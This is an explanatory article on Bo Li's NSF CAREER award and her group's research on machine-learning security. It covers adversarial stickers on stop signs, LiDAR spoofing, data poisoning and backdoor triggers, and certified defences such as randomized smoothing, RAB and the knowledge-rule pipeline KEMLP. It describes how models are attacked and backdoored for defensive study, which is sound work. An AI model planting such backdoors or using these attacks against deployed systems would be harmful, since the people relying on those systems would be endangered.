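# Bo Li's NSF CAREER award for trustworthy machine learning

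## What is the award, and what did it promise?

Bo Li is a computer scientist who joined the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign in 2018. She works on the security of machine learning, studying how people can attack systems that learn from data and how to build systems that withstand those attacks. On 3 June 2021, the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US federal agency that funds basic research, began supporting this work with a CAREER award of $500,000 over five years. The university's computer science department announced the grant eight days later in *NSF CAREER Award Positions Bo Li to Provide a More Secure Framework* (Seidlitz, 2021). Li said at the time that the money would help her add two PhD students to her group and buy the computing resources the project needed.

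CAREER awards go to tenure-track faculty, usually assistant professors, in the first five years of their careers, according to *Two CAII Faculty Affiliates awarded NSF CAREER Awards*, a notice from another Illinois unit, the Center for Artificial Intelligence Innovation. The notice puts the typical grant at about $500,000 over five years, so Li's was of ordinary size. UM-Dearborn's *Cybersecurity researcher Birhanu Eshete scores prestigious NSF CAREER award* puts the number of recipients at about 500 a year. NSF judges proposals on "intellectual merit" (roughly, what the work would add to knowledge) and "broader impacts" (what good it would do outside the field). Both terms appear in NSF's award abstracts, including one for a robotics project on CPS-VO, a website for research on computer-controlled physical systems. The programme also expects recipients to combine research with teaching,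 but Seidlitz covered only the research.

### The attacks, and two kinds of defence

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. If *f* is a classifier and *x* is an image that it classifies correctly, the attacker looks for a small change *δ* such that *f*(*x* + *δ*) ≠ *f*(*x*). The change can be digital, such as a faint adjustment to many pixels at once, or physical. In the physical case Li described in 2021, her team put printed stickers on a stop sign, which could make an autonomous vehicle's camera system mistake it for a speed limit sign. The example has become common, and NSF's *CAREER* entry for "Robust Machine Learning in the Realistic Open World", a separate grant of $599,991, opens with almost the same one.

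Li's follow-up work targeted a different sensor, LiDAR, which many autonomous vehicles use to build a three-dimensional picture of the road. LiDAR measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Li reported that a specially generated 3D object could "easily fool" systems that rely on LiDAR, and even systems that combine readings from several sensors.

All of this happens after training, when the model is in use. In data poisoning, the attacker instead tampers with the training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. A backdoor is a form of poisoning that is hard to notice. The attacker plants training examples that pair a chosen pattern, the trigger, with a wrong answer. The finished model performs normally on ordinary inputs but gives that wrong answer whenever the trigger appears. Li's research group, AISecure, lists backdoors in face recognition among its demonstrations. The trigger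 might be a particular pair of glasses, which would let anyone wearing them pass as somebody else.

Most defences against these attacks are trusted because they have withstood testing. Someone proposes a new way to train a model, runs the known attacks against it, and reports that they fail. Linyi Li (2023) explains in *Certifiably Trustworthy Deep Learning Systems at Scale*, a doctoral thesis that Bo Li supervised, that this doesn't prove the model is sound, because the attacks may just not be powerful enough. Stronger attacks have since broken many of the defences that passed such tests, leaving what the thesis calls, in a phrase borrowed from the field, "a false sense of trustworthiness."

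A certificate replaces the search for attacks with a proof. In the simplest case it establishes, for one input *x*, that

*f*(*x* + *δ*) = *f*(*x*) for every *δ* with ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *r*,

where ‖*δ*‖ is the size of the change and *r* is the certified radius. No attack within that radius can succeed, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. One widely used way to obtain such a radius is randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the majority vote. The guarantee is narrower than it may sound. It says nothing about changes larger than *r*, and it promises only that the prediction will stay the same. If the model was wrong about *x* to begin with, the certificate covers the wrong answer.

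For poisoning, the limit is a number of altered training examples instead of a distance. *COPA* (2022), which became a chapter of Linyi Li's thesis, deals with agents that learn to act from logs of what earlier agents did and what reward followed. It certifies the agent's choice of action and a minimum total reward, provided the attacker has changed no more than a fixed number of those logs. Its ethics statement warns users not to "blindly trust the robustness guarantee" where an attacker could change many logs or alter the training algorithm.

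### The idea behind the proposal

Li's case for the award started from an observation about people. They are less vulnerable to these attacks than machine learning models are. Few drivers would read a stop sign with stickers on it as a speed limit sign. Li inferred that a model could be made harder to fool if it had more to go on than the patterns it picks up in training, and she sorted the additional material into two kinds. Intrinsic information consists of properties of the model and its data. Extrinsic information is knowledge from outside, such as the fact that stop signs are octagons. (Li's umbrella term for both was "exogenous information", which is confusing, since the word ordinarily means information from outside.)

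The octagon example comes from the group's 2021 paper *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*, which includes the rule that a stop sign should be octagonal. Stickers that lead a classifier to mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign don't change the sign's outline, so a separate check on the outline can expose the error.

Li presented the inference as a belief, and the announcement contains no experiment supporting it. Her own LiDAR result gives reason for caution, because her 3D object fooled even vehicles that fuse several sensors and so have more information than a camera alone provides. More information helps only if the attacker cannot corrupt it along with the rest. The shape of a sign may be harder to forge than its colours, but that depends on how the system detects the shape, and an attacker who knows about the check can target it. The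 inference therefore needed testing, and preferably a proof of how much protection the additional information provides.

Seidlitz reports three aims, drawn from the abstract that Li wrote for NSF:

1. Efficient algorithms that automatically extract intrinsic information from models and datasets and use it to make a given model more robust.
2. An "end-to-end" pipeline that combines machine learning with human knowledge and inference, and that explains its predictions as a by-product.
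3. Security improvements and guarantees, demonstrated in real applications such as autonomous driving.

The first two aims follow the split between intrinsic and extrinsic information. The third requires evidence from outside the laboratory and is the most demanding, because a guarantee about small changes to pixels does not easily carry over to stickers, weather and camera angles. As reported, none of the aims specifies a benchmark, a target accuracy or a size of attack to withstand. That is normal for a grant in basic research, but it means nobody can judge from the award's own text whether it succeeded or failed.

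The aims do not name data poisoning or language models, both of which later became prominent in the group's work. A broad reading of "robustness" would include data poisoning, and the first aim does mention datasets. Li mentioned virtual assistants in the announcement, but only to show how widely machine learning had spread. DecodingTrust, the group's later evaluation of language models, is therefore further from what Li promised in 2021 than the work on certificates or knowledge rules is.

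### The official record

These terms come from the university's announcement, not from NSF's own record of the award. That record is in NSF's public database of projects it has funded since 1989, and NSF's *Award Search Overview* explains how to search it by investigator, programme or award number. Seidlitz gave neither an official title nor a number. Because the article dates from the grant's second week, it also doesn't show how much NSF went on to pay, whether NSF extended the term beyond mid-2026, when the five years were up, or whether the money moved during Li's later affiliation with the University of Chicago.

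The award number appears to be 2046726, because *COPA* lists "NSF CNS 20-46726 CAR" among the grants in its acknowledgements. CNS is NSF's Division of Computer and Network Systems. "CAR" is very probably short for CAREER, though *COPA* does not spell it out.

Illinois pages also give different years for the award. Illinois News Bureau's *Bo Li named 2022 Sloan Research Fellow* (2022) dates it to 2021, which fits the start in June. The Information Trust Institute's *Bo Li* page lists it under 2020.

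### Working out what the grant paid for

NSF requires the people it funds to acknowledge the money in anything they publish from the project. Nevada EPSCoR's *NSF Acknowledgement and Disclaimer 2026* (2026), a guidance sheet for researchers on a different NSF grant, gives the two standard wordings, which describe work as "supported by" or "supported in part by" NSF. Neither requires researchers to state the amount or say which experiment or whose salary the grant paid for.

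*COPA* describes the work as "partially supported" by the presumed CAREER grant, a second NSF grant, a Sloan fellowship, the US Department of Energy through Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an internal research project at Livermore, and an Amazon research award. The acknowledgment does not say how much the CAREER grant contributed or what it paid for.

The other funders keep their own records. *Safe and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, by Kailkhura, describes a Livermore project numbered 20-ERD-014, apparently the one listed as "20-ER-014" in COPA's acknowledgements. The project's publications include a 2020 paper on text generation with Li as last author. The same paper can therefore appear in the output of both a national laboratory and a university group, and adding up their lists would count it twice.

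Given NSF's rule on acknowledgements, a missing one is some evidence that the grant did not fund a paper, though authors sometimes forget. A similar subject is even weaker evidence that it did. Yang's doctoral thesis, *Improve and certify ML robustness by integrating exogenous information* (2025), uses Li's phrase from the announcement in its title, and Seidlitz named Zhuolin Yang in 2021 as the student working on the knowledge pipeline. These links do not show that the award funded the whole thesis, because Li had money for closely related work before the NSF funding began. Amazon Science's *Bo Li* lists a 2019 award for a project on trustworthy machine learning whose methods include "Knowledge Enhanced Logic Inference", which is close to the NSF award's second aim. Amazon, NSF, both or neither could have funded a paper on that subject, and only its acknowledgement line can narrow down the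 possibilities.

### The sum in proportion

The award of $500,000 over five years averages $100,000 a year, for two additional students and their computing. Some other CAREER awards have been larger. Birhanu Eshete's, also for research on the robustness of machine learning, was worth $619,838 according to UM-Dearborn, and the University of Maryland's *ECE Professor Ang Li Receives 2026 NSF CAREER Award* (2026) reports one of $600,000.

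Li also had support from many other sources. In February 2022 she became one of 118 new Sloan Research Fellows. The Illinois News Bureau puts the fellowship at $75,000 over two years, or $37,500 a year, well under half the annual rate of the CAREER award. Amazon followed its 2019 award with another in 2020, for a service to evaluate models for robustness, fairness and privacy, but Amazon Science does not give the size of either award. AISecure thanks sixteen sponsors, including the US defence research agency DARPA, NASA, Google, Microsoft Research and JPMorgan Chase.

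The later grants also show where the group's interests went. *Bo Li*, from the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, describes a project to build a virtual environment that automatically attacks AI systems and AI agents to evaluate them, and to find out how much access to a model an evaluator needs. It does not state the sum. Among these grants, the CAREER award stands out less for its size than for giving five years of support to one line of research, on terms Li had set out in advance.

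## What can be proved about a model under attack?

The award's first aim was to make models more robust by using intrinsic information. Bo Li's group pursued this partly through certificates, several of which build on randomized smoothing, a method from outside the group. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the version of its guarantee that became standard in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). Kolter later sat on Linyi Li's thesis committee, and according to the thesis acknowledgements, the project goes back to a visit to Kolter's office in 2018.

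### How noise yields a proof

Randomized smoothing wraps an existing classifier in a voting procedure. For a single image, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, it works as follows:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random Gaussian noise to every pixel value. The standard deviation of the noise, *σ*, sets how grainy the copies look.
2. Run the classifier on every copy and count the votes for each class. The class with the most votes becomes the prediction.
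3. From the count, work out a lower bound *pA* on the true probability of the top class under this noise, and an upper bound *pB* on the probability of the runner-up.
4. Compute the certified radius, *R* = (*σ*/2)(Φ⁻¹(*pA*) − Φ⁻¹(*pB*)).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. If *σ* = 0.5, *pA* = 0.9 and *pB* = 0.1, then *R* = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

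The third step needs bounds because nobody can compute the true probabilities for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to pick the likely winner and another 100,000 to estimate its probability. They accepted a 0.1% chance that a certificate would be wrong. The procedure abstained if *pA* did not exceed one half.

The formula follows from a worst-case argument. If an attacker shifts the image by *δ*, the cloud of noisy copies shifts with it, but the old and new clouds still overlap. Cohen and colleagues showed that, of all classifiers that give the top class 90% of the votes on the old cloud, the one that does worst on the new cloud has a flat boundary between the two classes, perpendicular to the shift. With this classifier, the top class's share on the new cloud falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*pA*) − ‖*δ*‖/*σ*). A shift of 0.64 is 1.28 standard deviations of the noise, which lowers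 the share from 90% to 50%. After any smaller shift, the top class keeps its majority under this worst classifier, and therefore under the real one. The argument doesn't depend on how the classifier works, so it applies to networks of any size. Nobody can prove a larger radius from *pA* and *pB* alone.

The distance of 0.64 is small. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, it allows an attacker to change one pixel value by 163 steps, 100 values by 16 steps each, or 1,000 values by about 5 each. An attacker who changed all 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 colour image equally could change each by less than half a step. A sticker on a stop sign that changed 1,000 values by 100 steps each would move the image a distance of about 12.4, nineteen times the certified radius.

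Certifying a larger radius requires more noise, which lowers accuracy. Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They measured certified accuracy, the share of test images that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least a given size. It was 49% at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1 and 12% at 3. Accuracy on unaltered images was 67% with the noise level that worked best for a radius of 0.5, and 44% with the level that worked best for a radius of 3.

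### A second kind of noise

The formula for *R* does not include image size. If the radius stays the same while the number of pixel values *d* grows, the change it allows to each value shrinks in proportion to 1/√*d*. Cohen and colleagues argued that *σ* can grow with resolution because a large image stays recognisable under more noise than a small one. But *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), with Linyi Li as first author and Bo Li as last, points out that measured radii are similar on datasets with small and large images. The paper looks for extra information that would support a larger radius.

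The standard proof has to allow for the worst classifier that matches the vote count, and a real network is rarely that bad. Li and colleagues therefore also measure the network's accuracy on the image under a second noise distribution, which rules out any classifier that matches the first measurement but not the second. They then solve an optimisation problem to find the lowest vote the correct class could receive from any remaining classifier after an attacker shifts the image within a given radius. If that minimum is above one half, the radius is certified, and a binary search finds the largest such radius. This fits the award's idea of intrinsic information, since the second measurement is a fact about the model itself. The method proves more about the same smoothed classifier but doesn't make it harder to fool.

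The choice of second distribution matters. For ImageNet, the team used the first distribution with all noise beyond a certain length cut off, which tests how reliable the network is close to the image. Their main theorem assumes that the network makes essentially no mistakes inside a ball that holds a fixed share of ordinary Gaussian noise. If so, for large enough *d*, the method certifies a radius of at least

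0.02 *σ* √*d*.

The first distribution must also be a modified Gaussian that puts more of its weight near the centre. With *σ* = 0.5, the bound is about 3.9 for a 224 × 224 colour image, assuming that size is large enough. For a 28 × 28 greyscale digit it would be only 0.28, less than the 0.64 in the example above, so the theoretical gain applies to large images.

In practice the gain is smaller, because sampling uncertainty quickly reduces the √*d* growth. Li and colleagues kept the total at 100,000 noisy copies and split them evenly between the two distributions. For models trained in the simplest way, certified accuracy at a radius of 2 rose from 25.5% to 34.1% on MNIST (handwritten digits), from 4.1% to 6.4% on CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of objects) and from 13.7% to 18.7% on ImageNet.

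Those comparisons all use the modified noise. Li and colleagues concede that ordinary Gaussian noise, with strong training and the older proof, does as well or slightly better. The ImageNet figures support this: Cohen and colleagues reached 19% at a radius of 2 in 2019, on a different sample of test images. Li's team replies that all existing training methods suit the older proof, and that training designed for theirs should do better. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it.

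An outside team has checked the measured gains. Gupta, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *[Re] Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, reran the published code on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with advice from the original authors. Their CIFAR-10 accuracies were within 1.7% of the reported ones. However, the second distribution brought no benefit with ordinary Gaussian noise, and in one case the average certified radius fell from 0.503 to 0.496. Gupta and colleagues lacked the computing power to test ImageNet, the dataset where the theorem matters most. The MNIST runs took more than ten hours on one graphics processor, and some CIFAR-10 runs took over 65.

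*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* acknowledges NSF grant CNS 2046726, presumably the CAREER grant, along with another NSF grant, the company C3 AI and the Sloan Foundation.

### Certificates for poisoned training data

To defend against backdoors, *RAB* (Weber, Xu and colleagues, 2020) moves the noise from the test image to the training set. It treats training a model and then classifying an image as one calculation whose input includes the training set. The defender adds Gaussian noise to every training example, trains a model on the result, and repeats this with fresh noise until there are hundreds of models. Each model casts one vote on the test image. Here *pA* and *pB* are bounds on the probabilities that a model trained this way chooses the top class and the runner-up, respectively.

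Suppose the attacker adds patterns *δ*₁, …, *δ*ₙ to the training examples. The theorem guarantees that the prediction is the same as it would have been without those patterns if

√(‖*δ*₁‖² + … + ‖*δ*ₙ‖²) < (*σ*/2)(Φ⁻¹(*pA*) − Φ⁻¹(*pB*)).

The right-hand side is the old formula, so *σ* = 0.5, *pA* = 0.9 and *pB* = 0.1 again give 0.64. But 0.64 is now the limit for all the alterations combined. If the attacker changes *r* examples by equal amounts, each change must stay below 0.64/√*r*. The limit is 0.64 for a single poisoned example, 0.32 each for four, and about 0.064 each for 100, which is equivalent to moving one pixel value by 16 steps. Weber and colleagues sometimes describe the limit in prose as a sum of magnitudes. A plain sum would allow only 0.0064 for each of the 100 examples, so the theorem allows larger changes than that description implies.

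The guarantee compares training with and without the patterns, but any false labels the attacker attached stay in place in both cases, so it does not cover their effect. Weber and colleagues accept that an attacker who only flips labels could still succeed.

For the image experiments, the researchers fine-tuned pretrained networks on small poisoned samples. These were 0.1% of the training data for MNIST (60 images) and CIFAR-10 (50 images), and 1% for ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The triggers were a single pixel, four pixels, or a faint pattern over the whole image, each with a magnitude of 0.1. Under the example's assumptions, the limit of 0.64 would cover 41 such alterations. The table gives results for the one-pixel trigger. Its last three columns count only test images on which the backdoor had fooled an ordinarily trained model.

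| Dataset | Models trained | Accuracy on clean images, ordinary training | Accuracy on clean images, RAB | Correct despite backdoor, RAB | Certified correct, RAB | Correct despite backdoor, best detection method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,000 | 92.7% | 92.6% | 41.2% | 23.5% | 64.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 59.9% | 56.7% | 42.9% | 24.5% | 31.4% |
| ImageNette | 200 | 93.0% | 91.6% | 38.6% | 15.9% | 47.8% |

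RAB only slightly reduces accuracy on clean images, and it certifies between a sixth and a quarter of the images that the backdoor would otherwise cause the model to misclassify. Methods that search for poisoned examples and remove them did better in practice on two of the three datasets, but they offer no guarantee against an attacker who adapts to them.

Most of the computation goes into training. Training a thousand models is practical when each one learns from 50 or 60 images, but not when each is a large network trained from scratch. For nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an input by looking up the most similar training examples, the team found a way to calculate the vote exactly without training many models. This method takes about 2.5 seconds per input and certified 33% to 42% of the backdoored cases in a dataset of spam emails. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, where such classifiers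 perform poorly, it certified less than 2%.

At almost the same time, a group at Duke University started from the same basic idea but reached a gloomier conclusion, that existing smoothing methods have "limited effectiveness" against backdoors. In *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2020) trained 10,000 small networks on 100 images to tell the digit 1 from the digit 7. They could certify 36% of test images against an attacker who altered at most two pixels or labels across the training set and the test image combined.

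The 36% isn't comparable with RAB's figures. Wang and colleagues limit the number of alterations but not their size, and they include changes to labels, whereas RAB limits the size and excludes label changes. Weber and colleagues unfairly dismiss the Duke paper as having no evaluation, though it reports this experiment. They credit much of their own success to an extra step that adds a fixed noise pattern to the test image for each model. At small radii, this step raised certified accuracy on ImageNette from about 20% to about 80%. Wang and colleagues also added noise to the test image, so that alone cannot explain why the two groups came to different views. The more important reason is probably that RAB's certificates guarantee less, which makes them easier to obtain.

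RAB's first version appeared in March 2020, fifteen months before the award began, so the award cannot have funded the original idea. The preprint has no acknowledgement line, but it cites conference papers from July and November 2021, so the team was still revising it after the award began. Weber, Xu and colleagues (2023) published the final version of *RAB* at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. It lists NSF CNS 2046726 among a long list of funders, many of which supported the co-authors at ETH Zurich. The grant may therefore have helped fund the work's completion. The Duke paper lists a different NSF grant.

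### Where the guarantees run out

Weber and colleagues state in the published version that RAB's certificates require a defender to control the training process and to know upper limits on the size of the trigger and the number of poisoned examples. A company that downloads a finished model from someone else doesn't control the training, so it could not use RAB at all, and it probably doesn't know the limits either. A defender who controls the training but doesn't know the limits can still use RAB, but without a certificate.

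Smoothing also lets an attacker try to make the system abstain. Cohen and colleagues note that a change just inside the certified radius can do this by pushing the vote close to a tie. The certificate still holds because the system has not given a wrong answer, but for a car approaching a stop sign, abstaining may be nearly as bad as a wrong answer.

A missing certificate doesn't mean that an attack exists. According to Linyi Li's thesis, methods that always determine whether one exists take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Practical methods give up some precision to run faster, so they leave some robust predictions uncertified. The thesis also develops GCP-CROWN, which analyzes a network's internal structure instead of sampling its outputs and is now part of a tool that has won competitions in verifying neural networks. Methods of this kind support only particular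 architectures, while smoothing needs only the model's outputs but has to run the model many times for every prediction.

Distance is a poor way to describe many attacks. Brightening every value in a 224 × 224 colour image by a tenth of the full scale is a change of about 39, far outside any radius discussed so far, yet the picture looks almost the same. The thesis handles such cases by limiting the transformation instead of the distance, for example by certifying every brightness setting within a range. On ImageNet it reports 70.0% certified accuracy for brightness changes of up to 40% in either direction. This is a strong result and addresses the problem with distance, but the defender must name the transformation in advance, and each new kind needs its own analysis. Certificates for small distances or brightness changes do not cover a printed sticker, for example. The thesis's acknowledgements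 name no grants.

These guarantees are harder to obtain for language models. Gaussian noise has no direct equivalent for words. The noise that Wang and colleagues used, which leaves each value alone with a fixed probability and otherwise replaces it at random, could in principle apply to text. But replacing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning and so change the right answer, and guaranteeing the same answer would then guarantee an error. A chatbot's reply also doesn't fall into one of ten classes, so it isn't obvious what the noisy copies should vote on. The method is better suited to narrower questions with countable answers, such as whether a filter flags a prompt as harmful. Model size is another obstacle. According to the thesis, its methods reached systems with up to millions of parameters in 2023, and large language models have billions. Smoothing can treat such a model as a black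 box, but a certificate based on 100,000 noisy copies would still require running the model 100,000 times for a single prompt.

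## Can human knowledge make a classifier harder to fool?

The award's second aim was a pipeline that combines machine learning with human knowledge. The clearest example is KEMLP, the method in *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*. KEMLP adds weaker detectors to the classifier that needs protection, called the main model. Each detector checks for one simple feature, such as an octagon in the image, and logical rules connect the detectors' outputs to the label.

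### How the rules vote

A permissive rule has the form "if the detector fires, the label holds". Only one of the twelve road signs in the KEMLP experiments is octagonal, so an octagon implies a stop sign. A preventive rule has the form "if the label holds, the detector must fire". A stop sign must be octagonal, so a missing octagon counts against "stop sign".

For a yes-or-no question, KEMLP scores both answers. Each rule has a weight, and an answer collects the weights of all the rules it satisfies. Agreeing with the main model counts as one more rule. The probability of an answer *o* is

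P(*o*) = exp(*b*ₒ + total weight of the rules that *o* satisfies) / *Z*,

where *b*ₒ is a bias towards one answer or the other, and *Z* is the sum of the exponentials for both answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose an attacker has altered another sign so that the main model classifies it as a stop sign, but the octagon detector doesn't detect an octagon. In this invented example, the main model has a weight of 1.5, the preventive octagon rule has a weight of 2.5, and there is no bias. "Stop sign" matches the main model's output but breaks the octagon rule, so it scores 1.5. "Not a stop sign" satisfies the octagon rule and scores 2.5. The probability of "stop sign" is *e*^1.5 / (*e*^1.5 + *e*^2.5), or about 0.27, so the pipeline rejects the main model's classification.

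If the attacker fools the octagon detector too, both answers satisfy the octagon rule, so the rule no longer affects the result. The scores become 4.0 and 2.5, the probability of "stop sign" rises to about 0.82, and the defence fails.

The veto can also cause errors. If the detector misses the octagon on a real stop sign, the probability is again 0.27, and this time the pipeline is wrong. The KEMLP team therefore trained the preventive detectors to miss as few real cases as possible, accepting some false alarms. They trained the permissive detectors to raise as few false alarms as possible, accepting some missed cases, because a false alarm from one of these pushes the pipeline towards a wrong label.

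Setting the weights was another problem because the main model was right on 99.4% of clean images. Ordinary training would have given it nearly all the weight and made the detectors useless. The team avoided this by randomly flipping the main model's answer in a share of the training examples. That works, but it also tunes the pipeline for attacks that corrupt the main model and leave the detectors alone.

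### When the pipeline must win

The team proved a condition under which KEMLP is more accurate than its own main model, averaged over a fixed mix of clean and attacked images. Suppose there are *n* detectors of each kind. A permissive detector casts a vote by firing and a preventive one by staying silent. Each has a truth rate, which is how often it casts its vote when it should, and a false rate, which is how often it does so when it shouldn't. The pipeline wins if

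*γ* > √( (4/(*n* + 1)) · ln(1/(1 − *A*)) )

for clean and attacked images separately. *A* is the main model's accuracy on the whole mix. To find *γ*, take the main model's accuracy on the type of image in question, subtract one half, add the truth rates of one kind of detector, subtract the false rates of the other kind, and divide by *n* + 1. The two kinds can swap places in this sum, and the lower result counts.

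For example, suppose the main model is always right on clean images and always wrong on attacked ones, and the two kinds are equally common, so *A* is 0.5. If every detector has a truth rate of 0.9 and a false rate of 0.1, the condition first holds at *n* = 7, which means using fourteen detectors for a single yes-or-no question.

The road-sign experiments gave each sign one rule of each kind. With *n* = 1, *γ* can't exceed 0.75, and the condition fails for any main model with an overall accuracy above about 25%. Every main model in the team's sticker test scored at least 45%. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the pipeline can still outperform the main model, but the theorem doesn't explain why it did.

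The more serious limitation is that the proof assumes the models make their errors independently, given the true label and whether there is an attack. Suppose five detectors decide by majority and an attack fools each of them 20% of the time. The majority is wrong about 6% of the time if their errors are independent, but 20% of the time if the same images fool all five. In that case, adding more detectors that are fooled by the same images would not reduce the error rate.

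An attacker who targets every model is trying to produce this second case. Such an attack also lowers the detectors' truth rates, which can break the theorem's condition even if the errors stay independent. KEMLP's detectors all use GrabCut, an algorithm that separates an object from its background, to isolate parts of the sign, and seventeen of the eighteen have the same network architecture as the main model. The team shows attacked images from which GrabCut still extracts the right border, but nobody designed those attacks to mislead GrabCut.

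### Road signs under attack

The main experiments used 3,888 test images, each 32 × 32 pixels, of twelve kinds of German road signs. The team compared ordinary training with two established defences. One, adversarial training, trains a network on attacked images. The other, DOA, is meant to protect against physical attacks and uses images partly covered by rectangular patches designed to fool the network. The team then used each of these networks as KEMLP's main model.

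To test the sticker attack on stop signs, the team digitally added stickers to 40 photographs. The ordinary network got all 40 right without stickers but only 2 right with them. With KEMLP's rules, it got 35 right with stickers and still got all 40 right without them. The rules helped less with the better of the two DOA networks, which was trained for this kind of attack. It already got 36 stickered signs right, and KEMLP raised that to 40.

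The attacks in the next table can change every pixel value by up to 8 or 32 on a scale of 0 to 255. Each cell gives the main model's accuracy without KEMLP, then with it.

| Main model | Clean images | ±8, attack on main model | ±32, attack on main model | ±32, attack on imitation of pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99.4% → 98.3% | 43.1% → 71.8% | 3.6% → 26.1% | 24.3% → 37.5% |
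| Adversarial training at ±8 | 93.7% → 96.8% | 71.8% → 81.6% | 13.0% → 30.6% | 58.6% → 60.3% |
| Adversarial training at ±32 | 74.7% → 91.5% | 65.6% → 83.2% | 29.0% → 41.9% | 66.1% → 65.2% |

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images, but the rules recovered most of that loss. KEMLP also helped against distortions that none of the networks had trained on. Under a strong artificial fog designed to fool the main model, KEMLP raised the ordinary network's accuracy from 34.2% to 62.8%.

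The meaning of these figures depends heavily on what the attacker knew. In the two middle columns, the attacker had full access to the main model and attacked only that model. For the last column, the team trained a separate network to imitate the whole pipeline's answers and attacked the imitation. Under this attack, the rules barely helped the adversarially trained networks. But the attack was weak. It left the ordinary network with 24.3% accuracy, compared with 3.6% under the direct attack.

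The experiments did not include a direct attack on the main model and all the detectors at once. The team explains that some steps in the pipeline are not differentiable, so the standard method, which follows gradients from the output back to the pixels, doesn't work. But an attacker can replace those steps with smooth approximations and follow the gradients through them. Until someone tries this on KEMLP, the table mostly measures how well the detectors withstand attacks designed for other targets.

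The team also chose the share of flipped training answers after seeing the test results. They tried eleven settings and reported the best for each group of tests: 80% for direct pixel attacks, 40% for stickers and 20% for attacks through imitations. A defender has to choose the share before knowing which attack will come. However, the team reports consistent gains across 46 attacks and distortions with the share fixed at 50%.

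KEMLP's acknowledgements list the presumed CAREER grant, a second NSF grant and an Amazon research award, so NSF and Amazon can both claim credit for the paper. It came out in June 2021, the month the CAREER award began, so most of the work must have been done before that funding started.

### Certifying the whole chain

*Improving Certified Robustness via Statistical Learning with Logical Reasoning* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) offers a proof of robustness in place of the missing attack. Its Sensing-Reasoning pipeline has the same basic design as KEMLP, with "sensors" that recognise signs or attributes and a reasoning step that applies the rules. Unlike KEMLP, it uses each sensor's confidence instead of a yes or no. The rules can also link sensors to one another, for example to specify that a sign cannot have two shapes at once.

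The reasoning step is a Markov logic network, which scores every possible combination of true and false statements. Each score depends on the sensors' confidence and the weights of the rules that the combination satisfies. The probability of "stop sign" is the total score of the combinations in which that statement is true, divided by the total score of all combinations.

The certificate has two stages. Randomized smoothing first limits how far an attack can move each sensor. If a sensor's average confidence over noisy copies is *g*, then after a change of size *r* it must lie between

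Φ(Φ⁻¹(*g*) − *r*/*σ*) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(*g*) + *r*/*σ*).

With *g* = 0.9, *σ* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.25, the range is 0.78 to 0.96. The second stage finds a lower bound on the pipeline's confidence in the correct answer when every sensor may take any value in its range. If the bound is above one half, the certificate holds.

This covers an attacker who targets every model, because the second stage assumes the attacker can push all the sensors to their worst values at the same time. It doesn't assume that their errors are independent. A coordinated attack therefore gains nothing within the certified radius. The assumption is pessimistic, because there may be no single change to the image that produces all those worst values together.

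Yang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a stop-sign sensor whose confidence could fall to 0.3 under attack, which is too low to certify. Another sensor detects the word "STOP", and its confidence stays at 0.9 or above. When the pipeline includes the rule that the word implies a stop sign, with an invented weight of 3, its lowest possible confidence is about 0.75.

### Why exact checking is hard

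The number of combinations doubles with each statement, so 25 sensors produce more than 33 million. Calculating the network's output exactly is #P-hard in general. #P is a class of problems that involve counting solutions instead of finding one, and researchers know of no efficient method for the hardest of them.

Yang and colleagues prove that checking robustness is at least as hard as this counting. Let *Z*₁ be the total score of the combinations in which the answer is yes and *Z*₀ the total for the rest. If every yes score is multiplied by *e*^*β*, the probability of yes rises along an S-shaped curve as *β* grows. The curve is steepest where the two totals balance, at *β* = ln(*Z*₀/*Z*₁). A robustness checker can test whether a small change in *β* moves the output by less than some amount, and repeated tests can locate the steepest point. That point gives the ratio of *Z*₀ to *Z*₁, which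 the counting was meant to find, so an efficient way to check robustness would also be an efficient way to count.

The result rules out a fast general method, unless the counting problems turn out to be easy, but small networks remain manageable. The team assumes that the two totals in the probability can be calculated, then bounds each one separately. In the cases they search, the extremes of each total lie at the ends of the sensors' ranges, so the algorithm can skip the values in between. The bound is always valid but may be looser than necessary. Certifying a road sign with 25 sensors took 5.39 seconds.

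The table gives certified accuracy on the same twelve kinds of signs, using the best noise level for each method and radius.

| Radius | Smoothing alone | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 90.8% | 96.0% |
| 0.25 | 88.4% | 91.0% |
| 0.50 | 73.2% | 75.5% |
| 1.00 | 61.7% | 62.5% |

The gain is worthwhile at the smallest radius and almost gone at the largest. Yang and colleagues highlight a larger gain, in which the rules raise certified accuracy at a radius of 0.50 from zero to 73.2%. But that comparison uses a noise level of 0.12, which is far too low for ordinary smoothing to certify such a radius. A defender could get the same 73.2% without any rules by adding more noise.

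The team also tested the pipeline on 4,810 news articles about nine companies' shares. Three language-model classifiers extracted the share price, the percentage change and whether the price had risen. The rules required these to agree, so prices on consecutive days had to match the reported change. If an attack could move each classifier's confidence by up to 0.5, certified accuracy was 94.7% without the rules and 100% with them. At 0.9, the figures were 38.4% and 58.8%.

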